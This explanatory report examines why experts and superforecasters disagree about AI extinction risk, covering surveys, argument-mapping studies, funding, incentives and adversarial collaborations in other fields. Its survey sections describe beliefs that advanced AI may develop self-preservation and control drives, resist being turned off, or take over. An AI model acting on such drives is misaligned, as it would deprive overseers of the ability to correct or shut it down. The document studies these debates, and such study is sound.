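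The institute's summary gives these catastrophe medians only for experts as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether professions differ or whether superforecasters have moved closer. It does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

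Superforecasters are therefore less worried than experts about only some AI harms. They gave a slightly higher probability than experts to a smaller event that resembles past accidents (a gap of 0.4 in log-odds), but in 2022 they gave much lower probabilities to AI catastrophe (1.8) and AI extinction (2.1), which have no precedent. The surveys had different participants and took place four years apart, but the pattern fits forecasters who rely on base rates. They would expect another industrial accident or cyberattack because these have happened before, and consider extinction unlikely because humans have survived for thousands of years.

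The LEAP forecasts also indicate how far evidence about the pace of AI could shift forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert's log-odds of catastrophe by 2100 are 1.7 higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, a difference nearly as large as the 1.8 gap between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022. By 2030 people will have a good idea which scenario was closer to the truth, but if that evidence moves both groups equally, the gap between them won't change.

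## What separates the sides on AI risk: facts, assumptions or social ties?

Most of the disagreement about AI extinction remains unexplained after accounting for whether someone is a superforecaster or an AI specialist, so researchers have studied the reasons people give, the ideas they know and the colleagues they work with. The sides disagree more about how advanced AI would behave than about present facts. It is much harder to find out where their beliefs about its behavior came from.

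### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing helped start AI safety research, argues that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods and that it would lead to human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his probability of doom as almost 100%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also thinks the dangers are serious, but expects humanity to overcome them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejects "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI.

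In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies transform societies but object to treating AI as a separate, highly autonomous species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this position by asking how transformative AI is and how much people and organizations will slow its effects. People they call technological determinists think AI will transform everything and overcome such obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make trials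 faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and want society to build defenses that don't depend on the models being safe.

AI ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also describes the complaint that AI ethics researchers' calls for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on. Both complaints are about priorities, so two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still take opposite sides.

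### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew eight technical terms.

Their answers clustered into two viewpoints, though an individual can hold some views from each. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

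The average ratings differed by job, though more on some statements than on others:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
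| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People's jobs account for roughly 19% of the variance in answers to the first statement, compared with about 3% if the same people had been sorted into groups at random. They account for only about 1% of the variance in answers to the statement about self-preservation. So the groups seem to disagree less about whether AI will develop dangerous drives than about whether people could still control it. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

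### Does ignorance lower concern?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. A system built to run a factory, for example, can't run it if someone switches the system off. The idea is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

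People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Among people familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further, citing the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have seen more of the key arguments than others. If that is right, some of the gap between the schools comes from differences in knowledge that teaching could reduce.

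But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in answers. Even that could come from the seven safety researchers alone. If all seven knew the term well or fairly well, and knowing it made no difference to anyone else's opinion, the whole sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.27, because those seven were so much more worried than the rest.

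Concern can also come before knowledge. Someone who fears AI catastrophe has a reason to read about it and will learn the vocabulary by doing so. Many of the safety researchers in the sample had joined an AI safety fellowship, which people seldom do unless they think the subject matters. Participants reported how well they knew the terms only once, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

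People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. While 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Knowing the term may partly reflect which writers a person reads. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could also attribute their worry to ignorance and say they would calm down if they understood the technology better.

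Field also ran a small experiment that tests the first explanation more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If people were calm because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings should have worried them. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but the shift could have been chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result makes it unlikely that reading one good essay would change skeptics' minds, but it doesn't show what a semester of study would do.

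### Where the arguments part

Another way to locate the source of a disagreement is to break down each side's argument and find the first step the other side would reject. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) applies this method to the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which AI researchers, executives and critics talk for two or three hours at a time. The current version of the study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

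For each guest, two language models separately summarized what the person had said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked whether the same person could hold both conclusions. On existential risk, they judged that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs were real disagreements, meaning one person could not hold both conclusions.

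For each of those pairs, the models listed the points on which the two arguments clashed. They labeled a clash a "root" if settling some other clash would not have made it disappear. The first version of the study sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The current version treats forecasts as a separate type and calls moral premises evaluative. These are the results for existential risk:

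| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ("X leads to Y") | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast ("X will happen") | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual ("X is or was the case") | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative ("X is good or bad") | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Facts are the most common kind of premise, but they cause only half as many root disagreements as their number would suggest. Causal claims and forecasts together cause about two-thirds of root disagreements. Moral disagreement is uncommon, which makes sense because both sides think extinction would be terrible.

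One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is nearly certain of catastrophe. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after an existential failure. Koçak and colleagues describe the general disagreement as design against emergence, or whether AI is an artifact its makers can predict and control or a process that can develop beyond their prediction and control. This is close to Field's division between tools and agents, though the two studies used very different methods.

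The pattern varies by subject. In arguments about jobs, forecasts were the largest source of disagreement, at 47.8% of roots. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. That sample was small, but it suggests the method can detect moral disagreement.

Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found none invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. For the later steps, including the search for clashes, the study relies on how often the language models agreed with one another. The models also had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of the evaluative ones, so the figure for moral disagreement depends on their guesses. Fridman also chooses his guests, who usually explain their views to him rather than answer an opponent.

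Even a perfect version of this study could show only where two arguments diverge, not why each person finds their own convincing, a distinction Koçak and colleagues also make. If an engineer learned in college that machines do what their designers intend, and someone else had tested that claim for years, both would state it as a causal premise and their transcripts would look the same. A low share of factual disagreement therefore doesn't rule out the influence of school affiliation.

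### Who joins, and whom they work with

People who choose to work on AI safety are more worried than other AI researchers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer machine-learning researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

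The organizers acknowledge that such a group probably leans toward people who had already decided the risk was serious. One commenter complained of an echo chamber, saying the organizers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organizer replied that attendees had soon chosen the featured essays by vote, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays.

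The leaders still disagreed a good deal. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. That is not much smaller than the 2.1 gap between AI specialists' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction in 2022. Another commenter listed five separate clusters within the field, including supporters of a pause and people close to Anthropic. People who join AI safety seem to rule out very low forecasts, but they don't agree on a particular high one. The survey doesn't compare newcomers with veterans, so it can't show whether people were already worried when they joined or became worried afterwards.

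*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how both could happen. It traces how effective altruism and related movements spread their ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In its hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes career advice from the same community and ends up building language models at a technology company. At each step, a larger share of the people the student meets are concerned about AI risk. The account is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure anyone's forecasts.

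To measure who works with whom, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords to classify each author as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. That is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), so it probably leaves out the mixed authors. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network, so the two fields are less isolated than the 83.1% figure implies. They are still divided, because only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random.

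Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, as happens in most sciences.

Researchers who never work together could keep disagreeing because they don't see each other's unpublished results, which is a good reason, or because they hear their own assumptions repeated until these sound like facts, which is a bad one. Counting co-authors can't distinguish between these causes, and it misses people who read each other's work without collaborating.

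### Who pays for AI safety research?

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave about $400 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which notes that its figures are often best guesses. This total is nearly seven times as much as Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, gave. A researcher who wants a grant has a reason not to dismiss the danger.

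Philanthropy probably still provides most of the field's money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which would weaken this worry, but its comparison covers only the individual grants its author could document, about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone seems to have spent more than that in 2025. The field does have more funders than in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began to dominate it.

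Concentrated funding could shape a school without changing anyone's mind. If a funder supports people who take the danger seriously, those people stay in the field and others find different work. The field's average risk forecast would rise even if every researcher reported an honest opinion. Testing this would require forecasts from both successful and unsuccessful grant applicants. The nearest evidence is indirect. LEAP's overall results hardly changed when its organizers gave less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism, including past funding.

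### Incentives on both sides

Commercial motives are the most popular explanation for other people's forecasts. In the Fortune commentary *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) writes: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. On this view, warnings advertise the product, because saying it could end the world implies that it is very powerful.

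Samrat X and Sharma (2026) share this suspicion but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, they think that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons to support a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

It is also unclear whether incentives push forecasts up or down. In an online discussion, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one person suggested that AI safety experts have a strong incentive to make the risk look high. Another replied that AI developers benefit from playing it down, because they would rather be seen as inventors of something wonderful than as a threat to humanity. The argument about incentives could apply equally to experts on nuclear war or climate change, whether or not their warnings were correct. Since incentives can explain any forecast equally well, they give no reason to prefer one forecast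 over another.

Incentives affect how strongly a person's statements count as evidence. Suppose an expert with nothing at stake would warn of danger 60% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who thought danger was 10% likely should move to 25% after hearing the warning. Suppose instead that the expert profits from warnings and would give one 95% of the time if AI were dangerous and 85% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is then only about 1.1, and the listener should move to about 11%. Learning about the profit motive cancels most of the increase, but it gives no reason to go below 10%. Messer's suspicion, even if correct, would justify ignoring the warnings but not concluding that the danger is imaginary. Similarly, a skeptic's financial interest weakens the skeptic's reassurance without showing that AI is dangerous.

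The surveys show little sign that working for a company changes ordinary employees' views. In Field's survey, which seems to have included only 14 industry staff, they were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also the group that most firmly rejected the idea that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which a simple commercial motive would not explain. LEAP's industry staff also gave forecasts much like everyone else's. Company heads have far more money and status at stake, but there are too few of them to study statistically.

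Kapoor and colleagues also point out that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, though the critics conclude that the only safe course is to slow it down. This counts against a purely financial explanation, because the two groups have opposite interests but share the most important causal assumption.

### Professional caution

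Academics and superforecasters may have social reasons to give low forecasts. A superforecaster's reputation depends on scored questions, and no outcome is likely to embarrass someone who gives a low forecast of extinction. But a safety researcher who gives a high forecast for 2100 faces almost as little risk of embarrassment for decades.

For academics, the pressure would come from colleagues who think talk of extinction belongs in science fiction. AI safety has also grown up largely outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, so an academic working on it may have to cite forum posts that colleagues don't respect. Some of Field's respondents objected to the methods in the passages they read. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that nobody with a scientific mind would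 extend a trend so far. They could have been protecting their reputations or applying the standard of evidence they use in all their work.

Anonymity should help separate sincere skepticism from fear of embarrassment, because people who hide their concern can admit it when nobody will know. Field collected no personal information, and the academics' average rating for "catastrophic risks are generally overstated" was still 3.27, which leans slightly toward agreement. Fear of colleagues therefore probably doesn't explain most of their skepticism. But they also tended to agree, with an average of 3.95, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

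## What have adversarial collaborations achieved in other fields?

An adversarial collaboration can show whether people who disagree will change their minds when new evidence arrives, which a single survey or podcast transcript can't. Scientists have used the method for decades, mostly in psychology and more recently in neuroscience. These projects have often produced better experiments and more careful claims but have rarely led anyone to give up a theory.

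### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" in the 1980s. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had run many successful experiments together on how people perceive motion. But they disagreed about the part attention played in the results, as Kahneman recalls in *Adversarial Collaboration*.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a protocol for adversarial collaborations. The opponents agree on a first experiment and try to identify results that would change their minds at least a little. Before anyone sees the data, they say how they would interpret a result that went against them. A neutral arbiter records these answers so nobody can misremember them later, much as Tetlock recorded political experts' answers in advance.

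Both sides accept that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each may propose a second. The arbiter controls the data and settles disputes. Everyone then publishes a joint article, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other. The protocol does not require the opponents to restate each other's views, although it would be hard to agree on a fair test without understanding those views.

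Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman described the method as new in their 2001 paper. A few months later, in their *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether it helps to let people take part in setting their own goals.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman proposed judging an adversarial collaboration by whether it led to surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. They did not require agreement, so a project could succeed even if the two sides remained as far apart as before.

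### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 dispute was about a puzzle in which participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

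Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused some of these errors. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some people might count every woman who is either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only friends. Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and expected the error to disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted the error would remain.

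Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Different participants estimated each number, and these are their average answers out of 100:

| Experiment | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants also estimate one unrelated group | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no other groups | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: participants also rank and estimate five other groups | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

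The first experiment supported Kahneman, because people made the error with both phrases. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment, in which the error disappeared with his phrase, and Kahneman proposed a third, in which it came back. Each follow-up favored the man who proposed it, and neither man had expected the extra groups to matter so much.

Hertwig and Kahneman both made limited concessions. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the intuition he had described. They agreed that the extra groups encouraged comparisons but disagreed about how those comparisons produced the error.

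In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. These results favor Kahneman, but a second story, about a man named James, produced no error, and FORRT's database entry on the original study, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the overall result as mixed.

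### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists had an unusually good reason to try adversarial collaboration on consciousness, because a researcher's school may have shaped the evidence itself, as politics may have done in economics. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes how Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, reviewed more than 400 experiments and found that the theory an experiment supported could largely be predicted from its design alone.

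The project, called Cogitate, tested two leading theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of neurons influences itself as a whole. Its supporters think the most important network is probably toward the back of the brain.

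*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment that supporters of both theories helped design. The supporters agreed in advance which results would count as a pass or a fail. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and invented characters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

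Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The first burst occurred but the second didn't. The main analysis found the predicted pattern at none of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, but at ten elsewhere in the brain.

Integrated information theorists had predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was visible, and some of it did. They had also predicted that areas there would stay synchronized that whole time, but the researchers found only brief synchrony.

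Neither side conceded much. Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the results did not confirm their prediction about synchrony, but one of them, Melanie Boly, suggested that the researchers might have sampled too little of the relevant area. Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, thought the second burst was missing because participants' minds had wandered. Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that when opponents face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they look for ways to explain it.

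Boly's explanation has some support, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to her side's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene's is harder to accept, because a related analysis found no second response even to pictures that participants had to check for a target. He could still be right, since participants didn't need to notice when a picture vanished. But both sides offered these explanations only after seeing the results, although the project was designed to commit them in advance.

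The experiment was also less decisive than it looked. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) points out that the predictions tested only ideas about where and how the brain might carry out the processes each theory describes, not either theory's core claims. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, a study with a similar design, argues that the two predictions about timing were compatible, because lasting activity at the back of the brain and a brief burst at the front could reflect different parts of the same experience.

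*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in another consciousness project. A test that is central to one theory may be peripheral to its rivals. Supporters of those rivals must add assumptions to make any prediction, and then have little confidence in it. The project therefore runs several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and asks every side to state how confident it is in each prediction.

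Consciousness researchers also remained divided after the Cogitate team announced its first results in 2023, and argued publicly over whether integrated information theory was science at all. But the project produced a large public dataset and identified two failed predictions that theorists now have to explain. Researchers are preparing to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

### Are conservatives more rigid?

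Political psychologists have long disagreed about who is most reluctant to change their minds. Some say conservatives, some say people at both political extremes, and some say that left and right are about equally stubborn. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from all three camps.

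The collaborators first had to decide how to measure rigidity. They listed 44 measures from earlier research and dropped any that at least one of them considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. Some of the old dispute may therefore have come from each camp using measures that the others had good reason to distrust.

The team then ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in total. Participants rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each claim, and rated the claim again. One claim was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives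 12.8. People with more extreme politics moved slightly less than moderates.

All the researchers accepted these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. They had deliberately not decided in advance how large a difference would matter. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference appeared in both studies, and those who think the two sides are alike can point out that it was tiny. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would have made it harder for both to feel vindicated, though Cogitate's pass and fail criteria didn't persuade either side to give up its theory.

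### A dispute that narrowed

The two sides moved closer in the 2026 project by Mellers and colleagues on minority salience, people's tendency to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority group. The researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the group is also a minority in their own community. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the main points of disagreement and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined.

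The two experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of participants' communities. People overestimated more when the same group was a minority both among the faces and in their community. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

The project did not compare AI assistance with the ordinary method, so it can't show whether the language models helped. A simpler explanation is that the question suited an experiment unusually well. The two sides disagreed about whether one effect existed, and the researchers could vary the two things that mattered.

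### What participants say afterwards

These cases might be unusual, so Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed and interviewed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, but only 29 people from 13 projects responded (33%). About ten respondents (34%) reported that beliefs had changed, seven (24%) reported no change and twelve (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

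Even the 34% may overstate how many people changed their own minds, because the question was whether "either of you" had shifted. Five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. If the results were usually mixed, few people had reason to switch sides, and one arbiter thought the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. But it is suspicious that everyone who thought the results favored one side thought that side was their own.

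The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody from an abandoned project replied. All 29 respondents came from projects that were published or close to publication. Of these, 27 said they would take part in another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only in particular circumstances. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse.

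### Why a forecast for 2100 is harder

None of the 17 adversarial collaborations that Isch and colleagues list narrowed a gap between forecasts in economics, climate or geopolitics. The economics projects were experiments on subjects such as bidding in auctions and paying for shared goods. The list therefore offers no precedent for using the method to settle a disagreement over a long-range forecast. It could have missed a forecasting project, though, because it comes mostly from a 2022 search for collaborations with new experimental or other empirical findings.

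A later project on income and happiness, by Matthew Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, also used existing data. The three agreed that higher incomes reduce the suffering of the unhappiest people up to about $100,000 a year, but do little for them beyond that. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that this assumes income causes the differences in happiness. Opponents who resolve their dispute can therefore still share a mistaken assumption.

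Laboratory disputes are easier to settle because researchers can keep collecting evidence. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, and both agree that a certain result is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is false. If two independent experiments produce that result, the scientists' probabilities fall to about 2% and 0.03%, so both reject the hypothesis.

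Repeated experiments can't test forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and most of the earlier events that bear on them are weak evidence. If an event is 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, observing it raises a 20% forecast to 27% and a 0.1% forecast to 0.15%. The two sides may also disagree about that ratio, because part of their dispute is over how early events relate to the final outcome.

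A long-range forecast is also easier to defend after a prediction fails. Boly and Dehaene could still defend their theories after a direct test with agreed criteria, but researchers can at least check their explanations with more electrodes or a different task. Someone whose short-run prediction about AI fails can say that the danger will still come later, and it may be decades before anyone can show otherwise.

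Unlike most of these scientists, forecasters can state their probabilities before and after a project, as participants in the AI risk projects have done. Researchers can then measure how far each side moved without relying on what people remember.

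## Have adversarial collaborations narrowed the gap on AI risk?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and paid them to work out why. After eight weeks each side could explain the other's arguments, but their forecasts were almost as far apart as before. The institute had designed the project partly to answer critics of its 2022 tournament. Karger and colleagues reported that four months of discussion in that tournament had not changed either side's views much. Some critics thought the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or had never met anyone who could make the case for AI risk well.

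### How the 2023 project worked

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the eleven skeptics from the tournament's participants. All eleven had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the concerned group, the organizers sought people they expected to put that chance above 10%. They began with names from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several people in this group also had strong public forecasting records.

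The project ran through April and May 2023, and participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics generally chose to work longer on their forecasts, and the organizers also asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The skeptics therefore heard more of the other side's case than the concerned group did.

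Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the remaining debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative.

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each.

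### Who moved, and why

These are the forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds (from 5.8 to 5.3). The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and another raised a forecast solely to correct a typing error.

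Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably pass useful rules.

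Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The last had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the project's definition of catastrophe, and so may have been no less worried than before. So at most two or three of the six changed their forecasts because of the debate. The project had no control group that made the same forecasts two months apart without debating, which would have provided firmer evidence.

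### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' arguments for their own side included the number of steps that extinction would take, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real examples behind the theory. The concerned group listed nearly the same arguments for the skeptics. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought that AI was advancing fast, that nobody knew how to make it reliably safe, and that competition would make companies careless.

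The skeptics left out a concerned participant's argument that *survival*, not extinction, would require many things to go right. Alex Lawsen, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, thought this argument described the disagreement better than the institute's own summary did. People who think disaster requires a long chain of failures will naturally forecast a low risk, while those who think safety requires a long chain of successes will forecast a high one. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one person who made the argument, so the skeptics may have left it out because they seldom heard it.

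Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people still felt misunderstood, and a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing. Even so, participants had spent a median of 31 or 80 hours on the project and could summarize each other's views this well, so it seems unlikely that they disagreed mainly because they hadn't listened.

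### How much could one answer change?

The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10%. This difference can explain the gap in their forecasts for 2100 only if learning the answer would change those forecasts, and the median person in each group said it wouldn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to find useful questions. One of these, *value of information*, measures how much one person can expect to learn from an answer. In their example, a concerned participant puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the participant's forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal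 the original forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The published values match a standard calculation from information theory, with logarithms to base 10. For a forecast of *p*:

uncertainty = −*p* × log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

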